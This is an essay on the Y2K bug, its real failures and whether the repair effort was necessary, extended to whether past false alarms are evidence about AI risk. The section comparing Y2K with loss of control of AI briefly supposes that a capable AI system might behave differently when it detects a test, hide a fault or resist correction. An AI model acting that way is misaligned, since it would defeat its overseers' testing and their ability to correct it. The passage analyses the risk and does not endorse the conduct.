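Myers (2000) reported in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* that the outage lasted two to three hours, but it may have been longer. At the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on 4 January, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre said that backup procedures were working by 11:45 p.m., nearly five hours after the failure. The backup at first provided only half the normal capacity, according to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*, and engineers did not finish the full repair until the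 evening of 2 January. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the photographic satellites had been almost blind for nearly three days, which the Pentagon denied.

Engineers had already repaired this system and tested the repair in sections, because they could not run a complete test without shutting the system down. Each section worked, but a Pentagon spokesman later explained that the sections "didn't fit together". This was the only significant breakdown among the several thousand systems that the Pentagon had repaired, 2,101 of which were critical to its missions.

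### Down's syndrome screening in Sheffield

Probably the worst documented harm to individuals came from a program at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. The program estimated a pregnant woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, using almost the same calculation as Loeb's example. It started from her age, because the risk rises with age, and adjusted for her blood test results. Doctors offered women with a high estimate a further test that could give a definite answer but caused a miscarriage in about one case in 200.

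From the beginning of January 2000, the program got the women's ages wrong. Chozos's thesis *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which reconstructs the case from the official inquiry, reports that the hospital wrongly classed 158 women as low-risk. The hospital told one of them, Jane Green, that her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome was 1 in 1,320, and she later learned that it was 1 in 80, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks*.

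Accounts of the consequences differ, although they draw on the same inquiry. Chozos writes that two of the women had babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four such births and two abortions among 150 women. Correct results would have let each woman decide much earlier in her pregnancy, though they might not have changed her decision.

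Within two weeks of the new year, a nurse at another hospital noticed that the laboratory was reporting too few high-risk pregnancies. She also found a low-risk result for a woman whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. When a laboratory officer asked about the program, the colleague who had tested it for Y2K faults assured her that it was fine. A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern in the spring. In May, laboratory staff corrected two women's dates of birth and saw that the calculated risk did not change. One of the program's original authors eventually examined it, and found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

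The program had kept producing plausible numbers for nearly five months. If it had stopped on 1 January, the staff would have noticed at once and probably nobody would have been harmed.

### Hundreds of smaller failures

The Senate committee listed several hundred other problems, most of them brief. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. English registrars issued birth certificates dated 1900. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch computers failed, and officers worked by hand until 19 January. In Russia's far east, a pump failure left 8,900 people without heat. On 1 January, Koskinen reported minor faults at five American nuclear power plants, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). The committee later counted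 seven, none in safety systems.

The list is a rough guide at best, because the committee relied heavily on news reports and could not confirm each incident or establish that Y2K had caused it. Some entries describe damage from the repairs. New software meant to prevent Y2K faults put so many errors into the government listings of Milwaukee's telephone directory that the publisher agreed to reprint them. The list also includes a Minneapolis emergency telephone failure that followed a system upgrade on 30 January.

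But many other failures probably never reached the list, since organisations had no reason to publicise them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described several. Deseret News reported that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said some people abroad had later denied their problems out of embarrassment.

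### "Crisis Averted"

The committee published its final report, subtitled "Crisis Averted", on 29 February 2000, the leap day that had worried programmers, and disbanded. It concluded that the threat had been real, that the spending had been necessary and that the United States had done remarkably well for a country with a quarter of the world's computers. It expected only minor problems for the rest of the year. It also thought the work had left lasting benefits, because organisations had replaced old equipment, documented their systems for the first time and learned how much they depended on computers. It wanted governments and companies to keep cooperating against deliberate attacks on computer networks, which it considered a more serious danger.

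The committee had spent nearly two years urging people to do this work, so it was not a neutral judge of whether it had been necessary. It admitted that it was surprised by how little went wrong abroad. It suggested that outsiders had known little about how much other countries relied on computers, and that countries that started late had worked faster by using methods and tools developed elsewhere. Multinational companies had repaired systems in their foreign offices and pressed their host countries to prepare, and contingency plans had worked better than expected. The committee did not measure how much any of these factors had contributed, so critics could still argue that much of the American spending had been unnecessary.

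## Whether Y2K was a false alarm, and what it says about AI

Some countries and organisations did far less Y2K repair work than others, which created a natural experiment. If the repairs prevented a disaster, those that neglected them should have had one.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that those places did fine. He had mocked the scare in newspaper articles in 1999, so he was defending a position he already held. He accepts that the work prevented some minor problems, but thinks organisations wasted most of the money.

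### Countries and firms that did little

Italy is Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italians repaired only critical systems, and many experts thought even that work was inadequate. In November a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. No serious failures followed. Russia, which also spent less per head than the United States, kept its gas flowing to Finland, as the Finnish gas company had predicted.

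Quiggin's other example is small firms. The United States had more than 23 million of them, many had done nothing to prepare, and few reported trouble. President Clinton's Y2K council said this was because firms don't report faults they can fix quickly. In surveys before 2000, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had a Y2K fault, and the public had heard of almost none of these faults. Quiggin replies that the small firms had successfully used "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then repairing it. He thinks this would have suited most systems in large organisations too.

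He also argues that people could have known this by mid-1999. Gartner had forecast that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as accounts and bookings began to run into 2000. That left 65 percent for later years, or about 1.9 failures for each one in 1999. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so by that ratio none would fail later. But the calculation treats all systems alike. Software that processed future dates would fail early, while a machine that used only the current date could not fail before midnight on 31 December. A Gartner chart in the Senate committee's final report shows a spike in failures of embedded systems at that point.

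Quiggin reasons that leap years must have caused only minor date faults, since nobody had publicised any, but there had been at least one serious case, described in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero, but it required a positive number. The plant shut down and some equipment was damaged. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard in time to override the same software.

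### What Cambridge University found

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, became sceptical before 1 January 2000, which makes his evidence more convincing. He had earlier been so worried that the bug influenced his purchase of a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 percent, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20 percent.

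Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, dated 11 December, describes what the university found when it checked its systems. Its 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges treated patients, ran particle accelerators, housed students and flew survey aircraft. Most of their systems had no problem. The rest fell into five groups:

- **Reset by hand.** Someone had to correct the date after New Year. Most of these were PCs.
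- **Harmless.** A heart recorder, for instance, would print the wrong date on a tape that doctors interpreted immediately.
- **Home-made.** Researchers had built these instruments and could repair them late without inconveniencing anyone else.
- **Patched.** These systems would have failed, but manufacturers supplied corrections. They included all the major equipment that had a fault.
- **Replaced.** Nobody could patch these, so the university bought new ones. They included intruder alarms and door controls.

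None of the systems the university replaced would have caused a catastrophe by failing. If an electronic door had failed, for example, someone could have fitted a metal lock in half an hour. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner who had done nothing about Y2K had "probably acted quite rationally".

Anderson gives too little weight to the patched equipment, which he sets aside because the manufacturers would have corrected it anyway. Those corrections were Y2K repairs, and customers who did nothing else still benefited from them. His survey is good evidence that most customers achieved little by checking their own equipment, but not that the manufacturers' work was unnecessary.

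### Replies to the sceptics

The comparison between countries has the same problem, because Italy did make repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with World Bank money, divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computer systems. Thomas reports that the result for 1999 was about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Across 50 countries, it ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

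These figures cover only 1999, so they probably understate how much more the United States spent than Italy. IDC's estimate of $134 billion for total American spending works out at about $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the United States may have spent up to eight times as much per line, rather than twice as much.

Supporters of the repairs say that less computerised countries had less to fix. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that countries with the oldest programs should have suffered most. He is right about Italy, but the argument is more convincing for poorer countries, and it was already being made before 1 January 2000. E-Commerce Times reported that the Center had forecast moderate overall damage before that date, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls.

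Late starters could also repair their software much more cheaply. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and people expected that to rise above $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut the cost to a few cents. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought outsiders had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999, though it gave no measurement.

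Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait for cheaper repairs, as Italy did. Waiting would have been a gamble in 1996, because forecasters expected costs to rise and somebody had to pay for the first tools. By 1999 the case against waiting was much weaker, especially for equipment that others had already tested.

Unreported failures support the case for the Y2K repair effort less than its defenders suppose. If staff fixed many faults before the public heard of them, the bug was widespread, but fixing systems only after they failed often worked.

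### Faults found in tests

Direct tests avoid the difficulty of comparing countries. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the time clocks used to pay workers stopped working. In 1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant ran a similar test, and the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

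Thomas, who collected these cases, had led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, and he took some of them from websites or from his own consultants. The blog post *Mini Y2K on the way* (Quiggin, 2005) goes too far in saying that there is no reason to believe such anecdotes, on the grounds that countries that did almost nothing were unaffected. Visa found that a tenth of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and planned to fine banks that failed to correct them. In December 1999, British card machines that looked four working days ahead started rejecting cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

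Test results also show how rare the faults were in industrial equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers. About 83 used dates, and about three of those had a date fault, or 0.4 percent of the total. Kraft could not ignore those three, since it would have had to destroy food that might be undercooked, and it could find them only by testing.

### What was real and what was necessary

The date fault was real, and some of the best evidence comes from Anderson. In 1986 he worked at a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager worked out that the software would start failing 180 days before 2000, when customers opened 180-day deposits, and that by New Year it would be unable to run even current accounts. Senior management angrily rejected the warning, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs. A bank that waited for such a failure would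 have had to rebuild its main system while unable to serve customers.

Even Quiggin favoured vigorous repair of the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, with the rest fixed only when they failed. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure. The program in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome produced believable results for almost five months. A silent fault like this in a small laboratory program may deserve more attention than one that stops a large machine.

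That doesn't mean all the spending was needed. Because the government agency for medical devices refused to run a shared information service, hospitals across Britain wrote separately to the same manufacturers and got the same evasive answers. According to Thomas, some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would buy replacements. The alarm itself could also have done harm. Anderson feared drug shortages if every medical practice did the same as one he knew of, which had begun prescribing 90 days' supply of essential drugs instead of 30. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes a warning that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

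No one knows how much of the Y2K spending was wasted. In a 2009 Slate retrospective, Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on Y2K committees, guessed that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent. Quiggin thinks most of it was not. Neither view is based on a proper evaluation. Australia's only official account of its Y2K programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

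Quiggin attributes the overspending mainly to the uneven blame managers faced. Those who recommended full repairs risked little, because if nothing went wrong they could credit the repairs. Those who recommended waiting would get little thanks if right and might face a lawsuit if wrong. He thinks this is one reason the panic was confined to English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are common. His account of the incentives is plausible, but his claim about English-speaking countries is not, since Sweden spent the most per telephone line.

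The evidence indicates that Y2K was an averted danger for banks, card payments and other large systems that relied on dates, but that the predicted collapse of society through embedded chips was a false alarm. The preparedness paradox helps explain why many people later thought Y2K was a myth. Thomas calls Y2K a "near miss", but engineers had removed many of the worst faults well before the deadline.

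### AI as "the new Y2K"

Several American commentators used Y2K in 2026 to dismiss the alarm over AI. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but says fear created a spending frenzy, and that companies profit from anxiety about AI in the same way. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, suspects that someone planned the AI panic in advance, though he concedes there is "no direct proof". COVID is an odd example for him to choose, since it killed more than a million Americans. Smith (2026) made the same comparison between AI and Y2K in November, in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*.

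If Y2K was partly an averted danger, calling AI "the new Y2K" is not very reassuring. It could equally mean that the danger is real and that people need to start working on it.

The historian Zachary Loeb uses Y2K to warn that talk of human extinction may distract people from the way AI is becoming part of banking, telecommunications, and oil and gas. By the 1990s, people who never touched a computer depended on computers for electricity and wages. People who refuse to use AI may soon depend on it in the same way, and on choices its builders made to save money. This is a good use of the analogy, because two-digit years also began as a sensible way to save money. But Loeb writes that Y2K cannot reveal whether AI will end the world.

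Others see Y2K as a model of success. The Center concluded that humanity can cooperate across borders to manage problems in its own technology. It credited the fact that every country faced the same threat and depended on its neighbours' repairs. AI meets these conditions only partly. A country that slows its AI development might give up an advantage over its rivals, which fixing Y2K date errors did not require.

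The two problems differ in other ways that affect how far the lessons carry over.

| | Y2K | Loss of control of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2000, for most systems | No known date |
| Fix | Four-digit years, or a rule for inferring the century | No proven method for very capable systems |
| Testing | Set the clock forward and see what happens | Testers cannot fully reproduce real use, and a system may behave differently if it detects a test |
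| Incentives | Managers feared blame for doing too little | Developers fear falling behind competitors |
| Resistance to repair | None | A capable system might hide a fault or resist correction |

Y2K had a deadline, which forced managers to decide and let everyone check the forecasts soon afterwards. Warnings about AI have no such date, so alarmists and sceptics can both go on believing they are right. Y2K spending also went on repairs that programmers already knew how to make. More spending on AI safety could produce useful research, but nobody can promise a solution.

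Some Y2K repairs failed even though the fix was known and the test was simple. Engineers had tested the American spy satellite system in sections, but it still broke down as a whole. The faulty program in Sheffield misled people for months, though it had no ability to deceive them. Testing AI is harder, particularly if the system can recognise what its testers want to see.

Incentives may be the most important reason to doubt that AI will repeat Y2K's overspending. The managers Quiggin described were safer doing too much, and the firms that sold repairs profited from fear. An AI company may also gain from warnings that make its product seem powerful, or from rules that burden smaller rivals. But it makes most of its money by selling AI, and it would lose customers during a long delay for safety work. This could lead companies to do too little of that work.

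These differences suggest that losing control of AI would be harder to repair than Y2K, but they don't show that it is likely. Anyone could prove the date fault with a subtraction, while experts still disagree about whether a future AI system would escape human control. Waiting to fix problems until they occur seems reasonable for many everyday AI errors, as it was for most small firms in 2000, but it would be useless for a failure that people could not reverse.

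### Replacing the world's encryption

A closer match to Y2K is the replacement of much of the world's encryption. Common methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve them, so post-quantum cryptography uses other problems that researchers believe even quantum computers could not solve in a useful time. In 2017 Thomas argued that Y2K should have taught people to avoid a single weakness that could affect many unrelated systems at once, and named encryption as an example.

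On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption, ahead of a deadline on 1 January. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat. But AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies joined the call, as did eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

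Migrating to post-quantum encryption resembles Y2K remediation. eSecurity Planet's *G7 Urges Organizations to Start Post-Quantum Migration Now* (2026) describes the G7's advice to list every use of encryption, begin with the systems at greatest risk, ask suppliers whether they are ready, and test. Replacements already exist, and old encryption does not resist removal.

But nobody knows when a powerful enough quantum computer will exist, and the harm can begin before it does, because thieves can copy encrypted records now and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca suggested a rule. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. The change comes too late if *x* + *y* > *z*. A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to switch is already late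 if such a computer is less than 25 years away. Fix on failure cannot help, since nobody can make stolen records secret again.

The replacement cryptography may also have weaknesses. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems of the type that several new systems depend on. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the American standards, but expects it to improve. Operators therefore need to be able to replace the new methods too, a concern that programmers did not have when they expanded years to four digits for Y2K.

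If the change succeeds and no disaster follows, people may call this warning a false alarm too. Governments could make that question easier to settle by recording now which organisations change their encryption, when and at what cost. Quiggin complained that almost nobody did this properly for Y2K.

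## Whether past false alarms are evidence about AI

People who call AI "the new Y2K" are usually arguing from probability. They reason that disasters are rare, but people readily predict them because a warning gets attention at once and the person who gives it seldom suffers much for being wrong. Most warnings must therefore be false, so a sensible person should discount the next one before looking at the details.

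This argument can hold even if some past alarms were correct. Doctors reason similarly about rare diseases, where most positive tests can come from healthy people because so few patients have the disease. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it.

### What a mostly false alarm is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inventors produce 1,000 technologies and 10 of them are dangerous. People raise the alarm about 8 of the dangerous ones and 40 of the safe ones.

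| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| No alarm | 2 | 950 | 952 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Forty of the 48 alarms are false, so sceptics are right that alarms are usually wrong. But a technology that prompts an alarm has an 8 in 48 chance of being dangerous, or about 17 percent, compared with 1 percent for all technologies and 0.2 percent for those that prompt no alarm.

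The alarm is informative because people raise it about 80 percent of the dangerous technologies and only 4 percent of the safe ones. If they also raised it about 80 percent of the safe ones, there would be 792 false alarms and 8 true ones, and the chance of danger after an alarm would still be 1 percent. Someone who says that people panic about every new technology is claiming something like this. If they are right, an alarm is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A history of false alarms can bring people back to the estimate they would have made without the warning, but it can't take them lower unless people panic more readily about safe technologies than about dangerous ones.

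By the shepherd boy's rule, a 17 percent chance of danger justifies a precaution that costs less than about a sixth of the loss it would prevent. But the US National Academies point out that treating every alarm as true protects people only if precautions use few resources and create no serious new risks. In the 1970s, for example, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form chemicals that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner describe how American officials, instead of banning nitrites, required bacon makers to use less of them and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical that blocks the harmful reaction.

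### Alexander on coffee and chain reactions

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to a social media thread about historical fears of coffee. He takes the thread to mean that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. He compares this to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish.

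Alexander then looks for a better argument that people might have in mind. Perhaps they mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or perhaps they mean that prophecies of doom always fail, but the warnings about overpopulation did not predict that everyone would die, and many people have died in wars and epidemics. His examples of mass death, which include the Black Death and AIDS, are weaker than he suggests, because they show that such disasters happen but he does not show that anyone predicted them.

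A more promising possibility is that the coffee story reminds people of many other needless panics. Alexander replies that people can just as easily remember dangers that society took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The reminder would count as evidence only if someone showed that needless panic is more common than needless complacency. He places that task "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

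Alexander admits that people on his own side make the same mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, has used the story of Rutherford dismissing atomic power less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now concedes that it shows only that experts have been wrong at least once. Experts have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. A single counterexample refutes someone who claims to be 100 percent certain, but few people do.

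An example's value as evidence depends partly on how someone found it. Alexander imagines an argument that Russia will beat Ukraine because it has good tanks. Russia's advantage in tanks would be slight evidence if a neutral observer had picked that aspect of the war at random. It would be almost no evidence if a supporter of Russia had searched a hundred aspects for a favourable one, since Russia was bound to be ahead in something. Likewise, someone who searches history for foolish fears will find one whether such fears are common or rare.

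Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. According to the thread, kings and queens feared coffee houses as places where people plotted revolution. Alexander notes that people did organise in coffee houses before England's Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

### How people choose the cases

A longer list of scares doesn't solve the problem if its compilers chose the cases by how they ended. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* includes only widely publicized scares that had run their course, so it leaves out the dispute over breast implants. These rules are reasonable for a history of unfounded scares, but the resulting list can't be used to estimate how often scares are unfounded.

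Lists of neglected warnings have the same defect. In *Warnings* (2017), the former White House official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy describe experts whom people should have heeded. According to NDU Press (2017), they then examine seven possible future catastrophes, including AI, asteroids and pandemics. A pandemic came within three years, which is to their credit but is little evidence about the other six. The book's reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) thinks they chose their warnings with above-average skill but never convincingly explained how.

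Allan Mazur's study of warnings about technology and health had a better design. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, Mazur planned to reassess an existing collection of more than 40 case studies with two or more decades of hindsight. Edward Lawless assembled the collection before scientists had settled many of the questions, so he could not have filled it with known false alarms. Mazur found that 18 of 31 warnings were valid, which partly answers Alexander's complaint that nobody has counted. But Lawless collected public controversies, so the study leaves out dangerous products that caused no controversy, which correspond to the two in the "No alarm" row of the invented table.

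### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's review covers more cases than Mazur's, and people who favour precaution often cite it. It appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of studies mostly about ignored warnings. While preparing the first volume (2001), the editors asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones, a gap Hansen and Tickner set out to fill.

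They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of their 88 cases came from four earlier works, one of them the American Council's list. They judged each case by looking first at the conclusions of international scientific bodies, then at those of national agencies, and then at published studies. They classed a case as a false alarm only if they had at least "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm, which they defined as 67 to 95 percent.

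| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Acrylamide, a chemical in fried and baked food |
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee as a cause of pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 | Computer screens |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
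| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin shows how good evidence can produce a false alarm. Researchers found that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats does not occur in people. Hansen and Tickner think nobody could have known that in 1977. AI researchers face a similar difficulty when they test a model in an artificial setting, because its behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use.

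Critics object mainly to how the reviewers sorted the cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) responded to an earlier version of the work, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He complained that the reviewers had labelled very uncertain risks "real". In some cases, he said, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. In another, they had assumed that children ate contaminated soil and counted this as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin, a toxic chemical, was real. Cox argued that such loose standards could explain why they found so few false alarms.

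The Scientific Alliance, in a comment that Cambridge Network published, objected that the test leaves out alarms on which no government acted, and called the level of confidence a subjective judgement. The first objection is strong. Setting aside the 32 undecided cases and counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share of false alarms from 4 in 88 to 15 in 56, or 27 percent. That is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. But the review also makes little allowance for exaggeration, since a small risk that people wildly overstated can still count as real. Its verdict on computer screens also doesn't show that they cause miscarriage, an effect that careful studies failed to find.

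None of these percentages is a base rate for warnings in general, because the reviewers started from cases that somebody had already called false. Their work is better evidence about how reliable the lists of false alarms are. Even if Cox is right about some of the 28 real risks, the supposed false alarms included the thinning of the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from other people's smoke. Anyone who relies on a ready-made list of scares should check each case.

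Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers. Their evidence can't support this, because the European Environment Agency had deliberately collected neglected dangers and nobody had drawn a fair sample of either kind. They also suggest that governments can quickly correct excessive regulation. Yet in their account of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, American regulators approved no new uses for about twenty years after safety concerns arose in the late 1960s.

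### Warnings that people ignored

Neglecting early warnings about tobacco did great harm. Isaac Adler suggested in 1912 that smoking might explain a rise in lung tumours, according to *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States. Many people attributed the rise to better diagnosis or car exhaust. Two studies published in German in 1939 and 1943 compared lung cancer patients with people who did not have cancer, and found that most of the patients smoked cigarettes. Scientists writing in English seldom cited these studies until much later, partly because of the Second World War, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

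In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in Britain linking smoking to lung cancer. The news was reaching the public by 1953, when tobacco companies launched what *This is not a pipe* calls a "formidable counter-attack". American cigarette consumption per adult kept rising until 1963. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century.

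The warnings about leaded petrol came before most of the harm. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how General Motors adopted a lead compound in the early 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, its chemist Thomas Midgley replied that it had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

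General Motors then paid a government bureau to test the compound on animals. The compound's manufacturer had the right to criticise and approve the reports before publication. In late 1924 several workers who made the compound died after hallucinations and convulsions, and New York temporarily banned leaded petrol. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a government conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

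Henderson was right. For decades almost all the research came from industry or from scientists it paid. By the mid-1970s, cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and Europe. Even small amounts of lead damage children's brains. When governments phased out leaded petrol, the lead in children's blood fell quickly. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in July 2021. UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* quotes the UN secretary-general as saying that the end of leaded petrol would prevent more than a million premature deaths a year.

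Tobacco and lead are open to the same objection as coffee when used as arguments about AI, since people remember them because the warnings proved right. They are more useful for showing how a true warning can look false for decades. The harm from lead was gradual, and the companies with the most to lose controlled the research, so the lack of evidence of harm was a weak reason to think lead was safe. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their systems, but unlike the makers of leaded petrol, several have publicly warned that their product could be catastrophic.

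### Which past cases resemble AI

Even an unbiased count of past warnings would not show which of them to compare with AI. The usual reference classes have different track records, and there is reason to doubt that AI belongs in any of them.

| Reference class | Record | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies in general | Very few caused a global disaster | Most could not pursue goals or resist correction |
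| Warnings about technology and health, 1948–71 | 18 of 31 valid | Many concerned chemicals and drugs that scientists could test directly |
| Predictions that humanity would soon end | None came true | Many were religious, and nobody could have recorded a success |
| Scientists' warnings about weapons they were building | The atomic bomb worked; the atmosphere did not ignite | Very few cases |
| Species that met a more intelligent competitor | Many died out after humans arrived | People design AI and choose how to use it |

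Sceptics tend to choose the first or third class, and people who fear AI tend to choose the last. Each choice assumes an answer to the disputed question. Grouping AI with trains and electricity assumes that it is a tool like any other, while comparing it to a rival species assumes that it may act on its own goals. The base rate therefore adds little to the opinion behind the choice of class.

Counting a narrower class of alarms can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in the invented example the people who built the technology joined in 5 of the 8 true alarms and 5 of the 40 false ones. Alarms that the builders joined would then be right half the time, while the rest would be right only 3 times in 38, or about 8 percent. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who helped build it. But other builders disagree with them, and nobody has counted how often warnings from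 a technology's builders have proved right.

Narrow reference classes contain few cases, while broad ones include cases with little in common. No rule determines how broad a class should be, but it helps to choose the class before looking at the outcomes and to include only cases in which the harm would arise in a similar way. Mazur himself warned against relying too much on such odds. Resources compares them to a bookmaker's odds, which are an unreliable guide to any one race.

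### Why the record contains no extinctions

The record of failed extinction warnings is also a poor guide to the next one, because no one would be left to study a warning that came true. This is an observer selection effect. Imagine 1,000 planets where scientists once warned that a new technology would kill everyone, and suppose they were right on 100 of them. Historians on the other 900 planets would all find that the warning in their own archives had been false. They would find the same thing if the scientists had been wrong on all 1,000.

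People can still examine the reasons behind each warning. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, critics sued in Hawaii, fearing it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. The physicists at Los Alamos likewise calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In both cases, the reason to dismiss the fear was evidence about the particular danger, and that evidence did not depend on whether earlier warnings had been wrong.

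## How forecasters use history to estimate AI risk

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way physicists could calculate that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so anyone who wants an estimate has to ask people for their judgement. The answers vary so much that the economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes about making up a number.

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has studied who gives which estimates of AI risk and how well those people forecast. It compares experts with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. They earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a couple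 of years.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reverses those two numbers, but her table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Participants made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams, which wrote up their reasons. The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, so it also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts about the distant future and rewarded those who came closest.

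A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humans died within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

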